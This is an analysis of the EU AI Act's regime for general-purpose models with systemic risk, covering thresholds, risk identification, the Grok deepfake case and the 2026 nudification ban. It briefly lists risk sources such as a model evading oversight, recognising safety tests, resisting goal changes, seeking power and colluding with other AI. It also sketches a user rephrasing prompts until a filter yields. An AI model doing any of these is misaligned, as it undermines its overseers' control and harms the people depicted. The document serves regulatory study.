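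A company that modifies someone else's covered model may also have to notify. It generally becomes the provider of a new covered model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute (1.2 × 10^25 for the 400-billion-parameter model). DLA Piper objects that fine-tuning with far less compute has sometimes changed a model's capabilities considerably. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that companies never release to the public.

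The guidelines leave a gap in notification for models below the compute threshold. A very efficient developer might train a model that matches the best ones with only 9 × 10^24 operations. Article 51 would still cover that model, because coverage depends on capabilities and the compute figure only creates a presumption about them. But according to the guidelines, only the compute threshold and the rule on modifications currently trigger the duty to notify. The provider would have all the duties of Article 55, while the Commission might not know that the model qualified.

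### Contesting the presumption

A provider may argue, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and it usually has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, since safeguards don't count as a reason for exclusion. Its arguments must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission considers benchmark results and how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 10^26.

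The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the objection. If the Commission plans to reject it, the provider receives a draft of the decision, can respond to it, and has access to the file. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a provider whose model is clearly behind the frontier could spend months on risk assessments that turn out not to be required.

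DLA Piper describes the test as qualitative and discretionary, and warns that it is hard to prove a model will never show an unexpected ability. That warning seems overstated for most objections. Under the guidelines, an objection mainly needs a comparison with other models, which benchmark scores can support without proving that every possible danger is absent.

### Designation by the Commission

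The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when no presumption applies. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The first criteria are technical: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The list also covers test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. In the version adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it.

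That last presumption settles only one criterion in the annex, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment before it designates a model. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

### A circular test

The Act calls these "models with systemic risk", but the main way a model qualifies is by its capabilities, without any finding of risk. Its provider must then look for systemic risks, and a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to those capabilities. If the provider objects that its model has no such risk, the success of that objection also depends on the model's capabilities under the guidelines.

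Hacker and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by reading a second requirement into Article 51. In their view, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk to belong in the class. The Commission treats the capabilities as enough and leaves the provider to prove an exception, so in practice the two readings differ mostly in who has the burden of proof. The wording favours the Commission, because "exceptionally" in Article 52 would make little sense if someone had to establish the risk first.

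The definitions are not completely circular, since one can measure computation and benchmark scores without knowing anything about harm. Designating a model for its impact is a bigger problem. If the Commission designates a model without high-impact capabilities because it has 100 million European users, the provider must assess systemic risks. Under Article 3(65), these risks must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so on a strict reading the provider has nothing to assess. The Commission would presumably reply that equivalent impact calls for equivalent duties, which is sensible but is not part of the definition.

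### The moving frontier

Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem", in which a model drops out of the definition while its users and its harms stay the same. In practice, this happens more slowly than the definition suggests. The Commission compares a model with its rivals at the time of notification, and an old model's training compute never shrinks, so the presumption continues to apply. Article 52(2) ties objections to the notification, and the six-monthly reassessment is only for models that the Commission has designated. A provider that notified its model therefore has no express way to apply for release from its duties as the model ages. Two equally capable models could end up with different duties if one provider notified its model in 2025, when it was at the frontier, and a rival notifies its own in 2027 and successfully contests the classification.

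If the Commission raised the threshold, older models would lose the presumption of high-impact capabilities all at once. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 models above 10^25, and only two of them, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, exceed 10^26. At a threshold of 10^26, the other 23 would lose the presumption. A company with a product built on one of them might notice that the model's provider no longer had to assess its systemic risks, but would notice no other change.

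### How many models, and how many providers

The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they accepted that the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but they expected it to cover hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria other than computation.

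These steps would reduce the number of covered models. Enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, as the chairs have called for, would instead reduce the work for models that remain covered. The provider of a model well behind the leaders could have almost nothing to assess. The Code already offers some relief for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has assessed.

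The number of models above the threshold has grown. As of July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, as exceeding it, and outsiders estimated that a few more did, according to *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). Epoch AI's latest detailed count lists 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. It includes no models newer than mid-2025, so the current number is probably much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 103 to 306.

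None of these figures is a count of legally covered models, because some of the models may not be on the EU market and Epoch AI had to infer many of the compute figures from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, although the model's known compute is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The proper place to settle such cases is the list of covered models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update, subject to trade secrets.

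The chairs' two numbers also measure different things, since 5 to 15 refers to providers and "hundreds" to models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers, so in mid-2025 the threshold was still consistent with the chairs' assumption, even if all twelve were active in Europe. A hundred models from the same dozen companies would mean more paperwork, but wouldn't add the small firms that the chairs had not drafted for. The chairs' concern would become much more serious if ordinary developers could afford 10^25 operations, which is likely as computing costs fall.

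### Attempts to change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (a legal act it can adopt without a new law) when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it gives no schedule or formula. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note put a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while the criteria for systemic risk moved down the list. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's MLex article *AI model providers' outdated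 regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Raising the threshold once would not help for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews, and reports that the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expected 81 models above even 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' more durable advice is to aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models and keep adjusting it. That would fit the Act's definition well, but a company planning a training run would find it harder to predict which threshold will apply when the model is ready.

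### Separating risk from coverage

Frequent adjustment would also make the frontier move faster. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rule on which models are covered. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would then be a decision about where to focus regulatory effort, and would no longer imply that a model at 4 × 10^25 had stopped posing systemic risks.

One of their possible criteria, a release date, would address the moving frontier, because a law that covered models released after a certain date would not stop covering a model just because a better one had appeared. Separation would also fix designation based on impact, because a widely used but ordinary model could then have systemic risks for its provider to assess.

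The separation would be awkward because the law would recognise some systemic risks without imposing the matching duties on the providers of the models responsible. Critics could ask why an image model that produces fake nudes of thousands of people escapes regulation when the law classes the danger as systemic. The present Act also leaves out most such models, though the omission is harder to see. A larger obstacle is that the separation requires Parliament and the Council to rewrite Article 3(65), whereas the Commission can do everything the chairs asked for with its existing powers.

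## Drawing up the list of a model's systemic risks

Once a provider knows that its model is covered, it has to list the systemic risks the model could pose. Measure 2.1 of the Code requires the provider to search for risks itself and list any that meet the legal definition. The provider must also list four named risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), whatever its own search finds. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls these four a "mandatory floor".

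### The two routes

Samwald and colleagues divide the first route into three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, starting from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1.
2. It analyses the nature of each candidate (Appendix 1.2) and its sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. It decides which candidates are systemic risks.

In the first step, the provider must consider general research, which can include incident databases, expert interviews and surveys of vulnerable groups. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel sends it or publishes. Under one of the Code's recitals, providers should also extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends. For example, if 1,000 employers use a model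 for hiring today and the number is growing tenfold each year, the provider should consider the risks of 10,000 employers using it.

In the first route, the provider starts with possible harms to public health or fundamental rights, then asks which features of the model could cause them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this route in the reverse order, starting with the model's capabilities. A provider that worked in that order would easily identify the risk of cyberattacks, since it probably tests for hacking skills anyway, but it could overlook a harm that none of its tests measures.

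The second route involves no such analysis. A provider doesn't have to show that cyber offence has a significant impact on the Union market. Even if its model is bad at programming, it must keep cyber offence on the list and can conclude only later that the risk is low.

This gives the provider much more discretion over other risks than over the named four. Each extra entry means more scenarios, tests and estimates, so a company has a commercial reason to keep the list short. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, welcomes the Code's requirement to search for risks to fundamental rights but objects that the Code leaves the identification of risks largely to providers. Hacker and colleagues are more critical. They describe a "fundamental rights gap", because the first route leaves it uncertain whether anyone will consider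 discrimination or false output in practice. Both descriptions are accurate, since providers have to look for risks to fundamental rights, but no particular risk to those rights is certain to end up on the list unless it forms part of harmful manipulation.

A provider that lists only the four named risks has no guarantee that the AI Office will accept the list, because following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the July 2026 amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, confirms this.

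### The five types of risk

Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk and then gives examples without assigning them to types. The table shows one way to sort the examples, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Type of risk | Examples in Appendix 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Public health | Public mental health |
| Safety | Major accidents |
| Public security | Critical sectors and infrastructure; illegal, violent or radicalising content |
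| Fundamental rights | Freedom of expression and information; non-discrimination; privacy and personal data; child sexual abuse material; non-consensual intimate images |
| Society as a whole | The environment; non-human welfare; economic security; democratic processes; concentration of power; hateful or false content |

Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they list candidate risks. A provider may still decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it would struggle to justify never having considered it.

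The examples include things that can be harmed (the environment), events (a major accident) and model outputs (false content). A fake nude picture could be listed three times, under privacy, illegal content and intimate images. A careful provider would merge these entries, because three separate estimates could overstate or understate the danger.

Environmental damage is a borderline example of a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that it qualifies because energy and water use typically grow with model size, and "reasoning" models use even more energy when they answer. The harm is greater with the most advanced models, but it comes from running data centres, whatever the model can do, so it is unclear whether it is specific to the model's *capabilities*.

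### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of a systemic risk by nine characteristics. Three are essential, and they repeat the three conditions of Article 3(65) on frontier capabilities, the Union market and the value chain. The other six only contribute:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier.
- **Reach-dependent:** the risk grows as more people use the model.
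- **High velocity:** harm can happen faster than anyone can respond, as when an automated attack hits thousands of servers overnight.
- **Compounding or cascading:** the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the damage lasts, as with an intimate picture that thousands of people have downloaded.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few people or events can do disproportionate harm, as when one person releases a pathogen.

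The Code does not weight these six or require a minimum number of them. In principle, a risk could be systemic with none of them, or have all six and still not be systemic because it fails to meet one essential condition.

The first contributing characteristic fits badly with the first essential one. On the level reading of "specific", every systemic risk must increase with capabilities or emerge at the frontier, which makes compulsory a characteristic that the Code treats as optional. A risk can have the essential characteristic without the contributing one only on the presence reading, which merely requires that frontier models have the capability.

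A lawyer could use this to argue for the presence reading, under which discrimination and false output qualify as systemic risks much more easily. The argument is fairly weak, since the drafters may have copied the idea from Recital 110 without asking how it fits the definition. Still, Hacker and colleagues cite the Code in support of the level reading, and this part of the Code is some evidence against that reading.

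Reach also appears twice. It is a contributing characteristic, and it is one of the grounds on which a risk can meet the essential characteristic of having a significant impact on the market.

### Thirty-seven possible sources

A source of systemic risk is a factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or together with other factors. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources, and the lists are not exhaustive.

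Four of the capabilities are dangerous because of what people could do with them: offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN and other weapons capabilities, the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Six others let a model do more kinds of work or do it alone: operating autonomously, learning new tasks, planning and forecasting over long periods, handling several media such as text and video, using tools, and controlling physical systems. Customers pay for most of these six, but they can also enable harm. A model that can handle a company's invoices unaided, for example, can also send out fraudulent ones. The last four affect how well people can control the model: the ability to reason about itself (for example, to recognise a safety test), to evade oversight, to copy, improve or modify itself or its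 surroundings, and to automate AI research.

Propensities are a model's tendencies, as distinct from what it is able to do. Half of the ten concern what it pursues and by what means:

- misalignment with what people intend;
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights;
- a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully;
- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have;
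- power-seeking, or harmful resistance to changes in its goals.

Three more concern the quality of its work, namely hallucination (presenting false information as fact), discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. The remaining two are colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. Two shops' pricing agents would be colluding if they learned to keep prices high together, even if neither shop wanted it.

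The last list covers the model's setting. Some entries concern how the model runs: its access to tools, computing power and physical systems, how easily it scales, how closely people supervise it, and how it interacts with other AI. Others concern release and protection, including the distribution strategy, how easily attackers can remove the model's guardrails, the risk of theft, weak infrastructure security, and a lack of transparency. The rest concern the model's use and surroundings: how many businesses and people use it, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, how vulnerable the affected environment is, and whether people use the model for unsuitable tasks.

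A single danger usually involves items from all three lists. If an AI agent commits fraud, the capability might be using a web browser, the propensity might be disregard for the law, and the affordance might be access to a company's bank account. The lists also overlap. A browser can appear in both the capability and affordance lists, because "using tools" is a capability and "access to tools" is an affordance.

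The entry on fundamental rights differs from the other capabilities because it describes a harm without specifying which ability causes it. The ability could be image editing, profiling people from their messages, or scoring loan applications. As a result, there is no test for it comparable to those that measure whether a model finds security holes or plans a week of work. Providers can use the entry to bring discrimination or sexual images into the capability-based part of the analysis, which is probably why it is there. But it doesn't help them decide whether the underlying ability is specific to frontier models.

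### Three candidates

The following table applies the nine characteristics to three candidates that Appendix 1.1 mentions or implies. The entries are judgments, and a provider could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Characteristic | Discrimination in hiring or lending | False output at scale | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Doubtful | Very doubtful | Doubtful |
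| Significant impact on the Union market (essential) | Likely | Arguable | Likely, through harm to fundamental rights |
| Can spread across the value chain (essential) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability-dependent | Mixed evidence | Errors fall, but belief in them may rise | Partly |
| Reach-dependent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High velocity | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes | Yes | Limited |
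| Difficult to reverse | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes, if many firms use one product | Limited | Yes |

All three candidates have several contributing characteristics and run into trouble at the same essential one.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Hacker and colleagues conclude that discrimination at scale is a systemic risk. They make a strong case that it meets the market condition. A biased recruitment model keeps suitable workers out of jobs, and biased credit scoring keeps borrowers from getting capital. Both effects are economic, so they would count even if "Union market" covered only commercial interests. Bias also easily meets the value-chain condition.

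Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on specificity is mixed. Some research they cite finds that larger models further trained on human or AI feedback show less explicit bias, while another study found that larger models are not necessarily fairer. Implicit bias, which shows up in a model's associations and choices even when it avoids openly prejudiced statements, seems to increase with model size in the Llama and GPT families. Much of this research covers models that have since been replaced, so a provider would need results for its current model.

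A provider can test whether the risk of discrimination in hiring is specific to frontier models by giving an older and a newer model the same CVs, changing only the applicants' names. Suppose the older model shortlists 40% of applicants with names common in the majority group and 34% of those with names common in a minority. If the newer model shortlists 41% and 35%, the gap is still six percentage points, and the provider has some evidence that the risk is not specific to the frontier. A gap of 12 points in the newer model would suggest that it is.

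Such tests sometimes require sensitive data, for instance on ethnicity. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed providers of AI models to process this data to detect and correct bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and they apply the required safeguards. The article doesn't require providers to test for bias, but it makes it harder for them to argue that data protection law prevented them from investigating.

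Hacker and colleagues also argue that the same bias does more damage in the most advanced models because people use them more widely and trust them more. The point about wider use is true but seems to belong to a different condition. Having many users can establish an impact on the market, but not that the risk comes from a frontier capability. The point about trust is better, at least where people trust a model because it is more capable and so stop checking its decisions.

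A provider could defensibly leave discrimination off the list if its tests found no more bias than in older models and nobody was using the new model in a substantially different way. Leaving it off would be much harder to defend for a model that could run a whole recruitment process by itself. The AI Act's separate rules for recruitment and credit-scoring systems will not cover this risk until they start to apply on 2 December 2027.

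### False output at scale

False output is the weakest candidate of the three. Hacker and colleagues report a 2024 study of references for systematic reviews in which GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40% and GPT-4 a rate of 29%. In a 2025 study, specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had rates of 17% and 33%. These figures come from old models and different tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model is wrong. The trend matters more. Hacker and colleagues also cite studies that found error rates fall with model size and with each generation, so if the risk is the rate of false answers, it is lower at the frontier.

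The best counterargument is that people may believe a better model's mistakes more often, because the model writes convincingly and cites plausible sources. In an invented example, an older model gives 100 false answers in every 1,000, and users act on 20% of them, so 20 answers mislead someone. A newer model gives only 30 false answers, but users act on 80% of them, so 24 mislead someone. The newer model causes more harm despite its lower error rate, but the increase is only 20%, which might not be enough to make the risk specific to the frontier.

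Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road" to recognising hallucinations as a systemic risk. Their statement that the Code explicitly recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk is slightly overstated. Appendix 1.3 lists a tendency to hallucinate as a *source* of risk, and Appendix 1.1 gives false content as an example of what may lead to a risk. A risk from hallucination must still meet the three essential conditions.

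This candidate also differs in scale from individual cases, however serious. ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues regard such an error as a grave harm to one person that may not be a systemic risk if it remains exceptional. A provider could defensibly leave false output off its list because error rates were falling, as long as it had also checked whether users were acting on the remaining errors more often. Deliberate large-scale deception goes on the list regardless, because it comes under harmful manipulation.

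### Sexual images made without consent

A recent case involving a signatory illustrates the third candidate. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures that undressed children or put them in sexualised positions. She cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Estimates of the total differ widely. Euronews wrote in May 2026 of millions of sexually explicit images of women and children, while The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) mentions thousands of nude images. These estimates may differ partly because "sexually explicit" and "nude" describe different sets of pictures.

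According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, Grok could produce sexualised deepfakes from ordinary photos that people had posted online. On 7 January 2026, Jaruszewski reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing such images of prominent women and minors. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

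Under the first route, xAI had plenty of reason to consider this danger, since Appendix 1.1 lists both child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Several sources of risk from Appendix 1.3 were also present: the ability to handle both text and images, a huge number of users, a permissive release strategy and weak guardrails.

This risk is again hard to describe as specific to advanced models, because much less advanced image models could already produce fake nudes. Grok made the images easier to produce, and users could immediately share them on the social network it was built into. Vergnolle attributes much of the difference between Grok and other chatbots to missing safeguards. If so, the extra risk came mainly from how the company released the product, and only partly from what the model could do.

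That distinction also affects xAI's competitors. The European Commission disregards safeguards when it decides whether a model is covered. If providers also identify risks before counting safeguards, and if realistic image editing is enough to make this risk systemic, then every provider of a covered model with that ability has to list the risk, including those whose filters work well. If the ability is too common to make the risk systemic, xAI didn't have to list it either, although its product caused the scandal. All of this assumes that a covered model made the pictures. If a separate image generator made them, that generator would have to qualify as a covered model on its own.

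In 2025 a provider could have defended leaving this risk off the list by pointing to older models that could do the same. That argument has been much less convincing since January 2026, because Measure 2.1 requires providers to take account of serious incidents involving their own and similar models, and the Grok case showed how much harm an advanced chatbot can add when it combines image editing with a large audience. It is safer to list the risk and show that the filters make it acceptable. The provider would have to test the filters, but it should be doing that anyway.

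### How the AI Act and the Digital Services Act share the Grok case

X is also a very large online platform under the DSA, so Article 34 requires it to assess four categories of systemic risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and a group that includes gender-based violence, public health and harm to minors. The Grok images fall into at least three of these categories, and the difficulties with the AI Act's definition don't arise under the DSA.

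To avoid double work, Recital 118 of the AI Act gives the DSA priority for models embedded in very large platforms. The matching AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge in the model that the DSA doesn't cover. Since the DSA covers sexual images made without consent, X should have caught the problem first, in its own risk assessment.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on its systemic risks mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The European Commission's investigation under the DSA was still open in early December 2026.

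The omission exposes a weakness in Recital 118. If the presumption applied automatically, xAI could treat its duty to assess the risk as met by an assessment that X never made. Hacker and colleagues argue that giving priority to the DSA can work only if the platform's assessment covers the combined effects of the AI and the platform. That is the sensible reading, and the wording allows it, because a presumption can be rebutted and a recital can't cancel the duties in Article 55.

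The amending regulation keeps the same order. Under its recital 32, the DSA risk assessment is the "first point of entry" for AI systems embedded in very large platforms, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, but the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. On that wording, if xAI gave the AI Office evidence about Grok, the Commission might not be able to use it in the DSA case against X without the company's consent.

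### The ban of December 2026

Legislators also responded with a ban that doesn't depend on systemic risk. Article 5 of the AI Act now prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

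The ban covers providers of a system intended to make the prohibited material. It also covers providers of a system that was not intended to make it but does so foreseeably and reproducibly, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second situation closely matches the accusations against Grok. Examples of safeguards in Recital 12 of the amending regulation include cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A person or company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material.

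The ban applies to both simple apps and advanced chatbots, so it covers the older image tools that the rules on systemic risk leave out. But it doesn't cover a realistic picture of a partly undressed adult if the picture shows no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. For example, using AI to show a colleague in underwear without her consent could fall outside the ban, though other laws might apply. Providers still have reason to consider the risk under the Code, because of this gap and because a banned practice can still happen.

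Enforcement is uneven so far. The Brussels Times reported that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. National enforcement matters most for small "nudification" apps, because the amending regulation gives the Commission the enforcement powers for AI systems embedded in a very large platform such as X.

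### Writing risk scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires one or more "appropriate" scenarios for every risk on the list, from either route. A scenario describes how the risk might materialise. The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios each risk needs or how detailed they must be.

A scenario for sexual images could begin with a pupil who uploads a classmate's photo to an app built on the model. The filter blocks the first request, but the pupil rephrases it until it works and shares the wording in a group chat. By the next day, hundreds of pupils have used it. The provider can work out from this scenario what to test: how often rephrased requests get past the filter, how quickly its staff notice a sudden increase in such requests, and whether an app developer can switch the filter off.

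Providers use the scenarios later, when they model the risk in detail. They also use them to help determine whether a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For a given risk, the new model can't count as "similarly safe or safer" if the provider reasonably foresees a materially different scenario for that risk.

The Code requires scenarios only for risks already on the list. This order seems wrong for difficult candidates, because writing a scenario is often the best way to find out whether a risk depends on a frontier capability. For example, a provider that rejects discrimination as a candidate never has to describe how it would happen. Providers may write scenarios earlier, and doing so would be good practice for borderline candidates.

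### Have providers identified any other risks?

The results of the first route should appear in the Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it searched for risks under the five types and to describe and justify the systemic risks it found. It doesn't expressly require the provider to list the candidates it rejected or explain why it rejected them.

A Framework must explain how the company decides whether each identified risk is acceptable, so a Framework with criteria for only the four named risks suggests that the company's own search found no others. A published summary is weaker evidence, because the company may have left out a fifth risk that it found.

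There is some reason to expect providers to draw up short lists. ALLAI argues that Frameworks and Model Reports largely formalise what the companies were already doing, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It also argues that emerging safety practice often neglects fundamental rights or treats them as a purely technical matter. The expectation of short lists is an inference from the documents' origins. Neither ALLAI nor Hacker and colleagues give an example of a provider that added a fifth risk, or that considered one and explained why it was not systemic, so their criticism is more about what the Code permits than what providers have been shown to do.

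The AI Office is better placed to find out, because it receives the full reports and can ask providers which risks they considered and rejected, and why. It can also publish information about a risk such as sexual images, and every signatory would then have to take that information into account, where relevant, when it next compiled its list.

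## How the four named risks were chosen

Under Recital 116 of the AI Act, the Code should help establish a "risk taxonomy", but no article of the Act specifies which risks to include. Recital 110 comes closest to a list, with two groups of examples. The first is broad harms, such as major accidents and damage to democratic processes. The second is dangers that "international approaches" had identified by the time the Act passed, including CBRN, cyberattacks and discrimination. The table compares the recital, as the European Commission reproduces it, with the final Code. The "open list" is the examples in Appendix 1.1, which a provider must consider but may reject.

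| Example in Recital 110 | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Named risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Named risk |
| Problems of control and alignment | Named risk (loss of control) |
| Self-replication and training other models | Merged into loss of control |
| Disinformation; harm to democratic processes | Partly merged into harmful manipulation, otherwise open list |
| Tool use, physical systems, critical infrastructure | Sources of risk; infrastructure also appears under cyber offence and on the open list |
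| Harmful bias and discrimination | Open list |
| Harm to privacy | Open list |
| Major accidents, critical sectors, public health | Open list |
| Illegal, false or discriminatory content | Open list |
| Chain reactions | A contributing characteristic of systemic risks |

CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control each correspond closely to an entry in Recital 110. Harmful manipulation corresponds less closely, since the recital doesn't use the word "manipulation". The drafters seem to have assembled this risk from the recital's references to disinformation and threats to democracy. Bias and discrimination also have their own entry in the recital, and they were a named risk in the first two drafts of the Code but not in the final version.

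### From six compulsory risks to four

The chairs and vice-chairs produced three drafts before the final text. The first appeared in November 2024 and included a taxonomy of systemic risks, as the European Commission announced in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. It also allowed providers to identify other risks, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance.

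The chairs gave no criteria for this selection. They asked participants in the drafting process what makes a risk systemic, which other risks should be added to the main list, and how the taxonomy should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (19 December 2024) reduced the six compulsory risks to five. It merged automated AI research into loss of control, which it renamed "loss of human oversight". It kept discrimination but noted that the entry did not cover intentional misuse or lawful free expression. Signatories also had to consider a second list of risks, which included privacy, sexual abuse material, intimate images, infrastructure failures and economic stability.

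This time the chairs explained how they had chosen. They had asked whether a risk met the legal definition and whether it was fast, cascading, irreversible or asymmetric. They had also applied three practical tests:

- whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk;
- whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it;
- whether someone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed.

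They did not specifically explain why they moved automated AI research. The most likely reason is that doing AI research is a capability, and they wrote in their notes that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves". The December draft added it to the list of risk sources at the same time.

The merger narrowed the risk. In November the chairs had worried that automated research could greatly speed up AI development. The final text, from July 2025, mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models" only as something that might lead people to lose control of a model. Suppose a company uses its model to do a year of research in a month, while its staff can still direct and shut down every system involved. The November list would have covered that acceleration as a risk in its own right, but the final list covers it only if it could lead to a loss of control.

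The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Four compulsory risks remained, and discrimination moved to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" through the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platform companies.

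| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, renamed | Compulsory, old name restored | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
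| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Open list |
| Privacy | Optional | For consideration | Optional | Open list |
| Sexual abuse material and intimate images | Open question | For consideration | Optional | Open list |

The wording of the second list also weakened in March. In December, signatories would "commit to considering" the additional risks. In March, the chairs described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". They said this would keep the Code flexible and avoid fixing too small a set of risks at a time of high uncertainty. Critics saw a hierarchy in which a company could ignore every risk below the top four.

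### The protest of March 2025

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who had negotiated the Act. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributed the letter to seven members of the European Parliament who were rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act, handling it for the Parliament or for their political groups. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that the minister who had negotiated the Act was also behind the letter.

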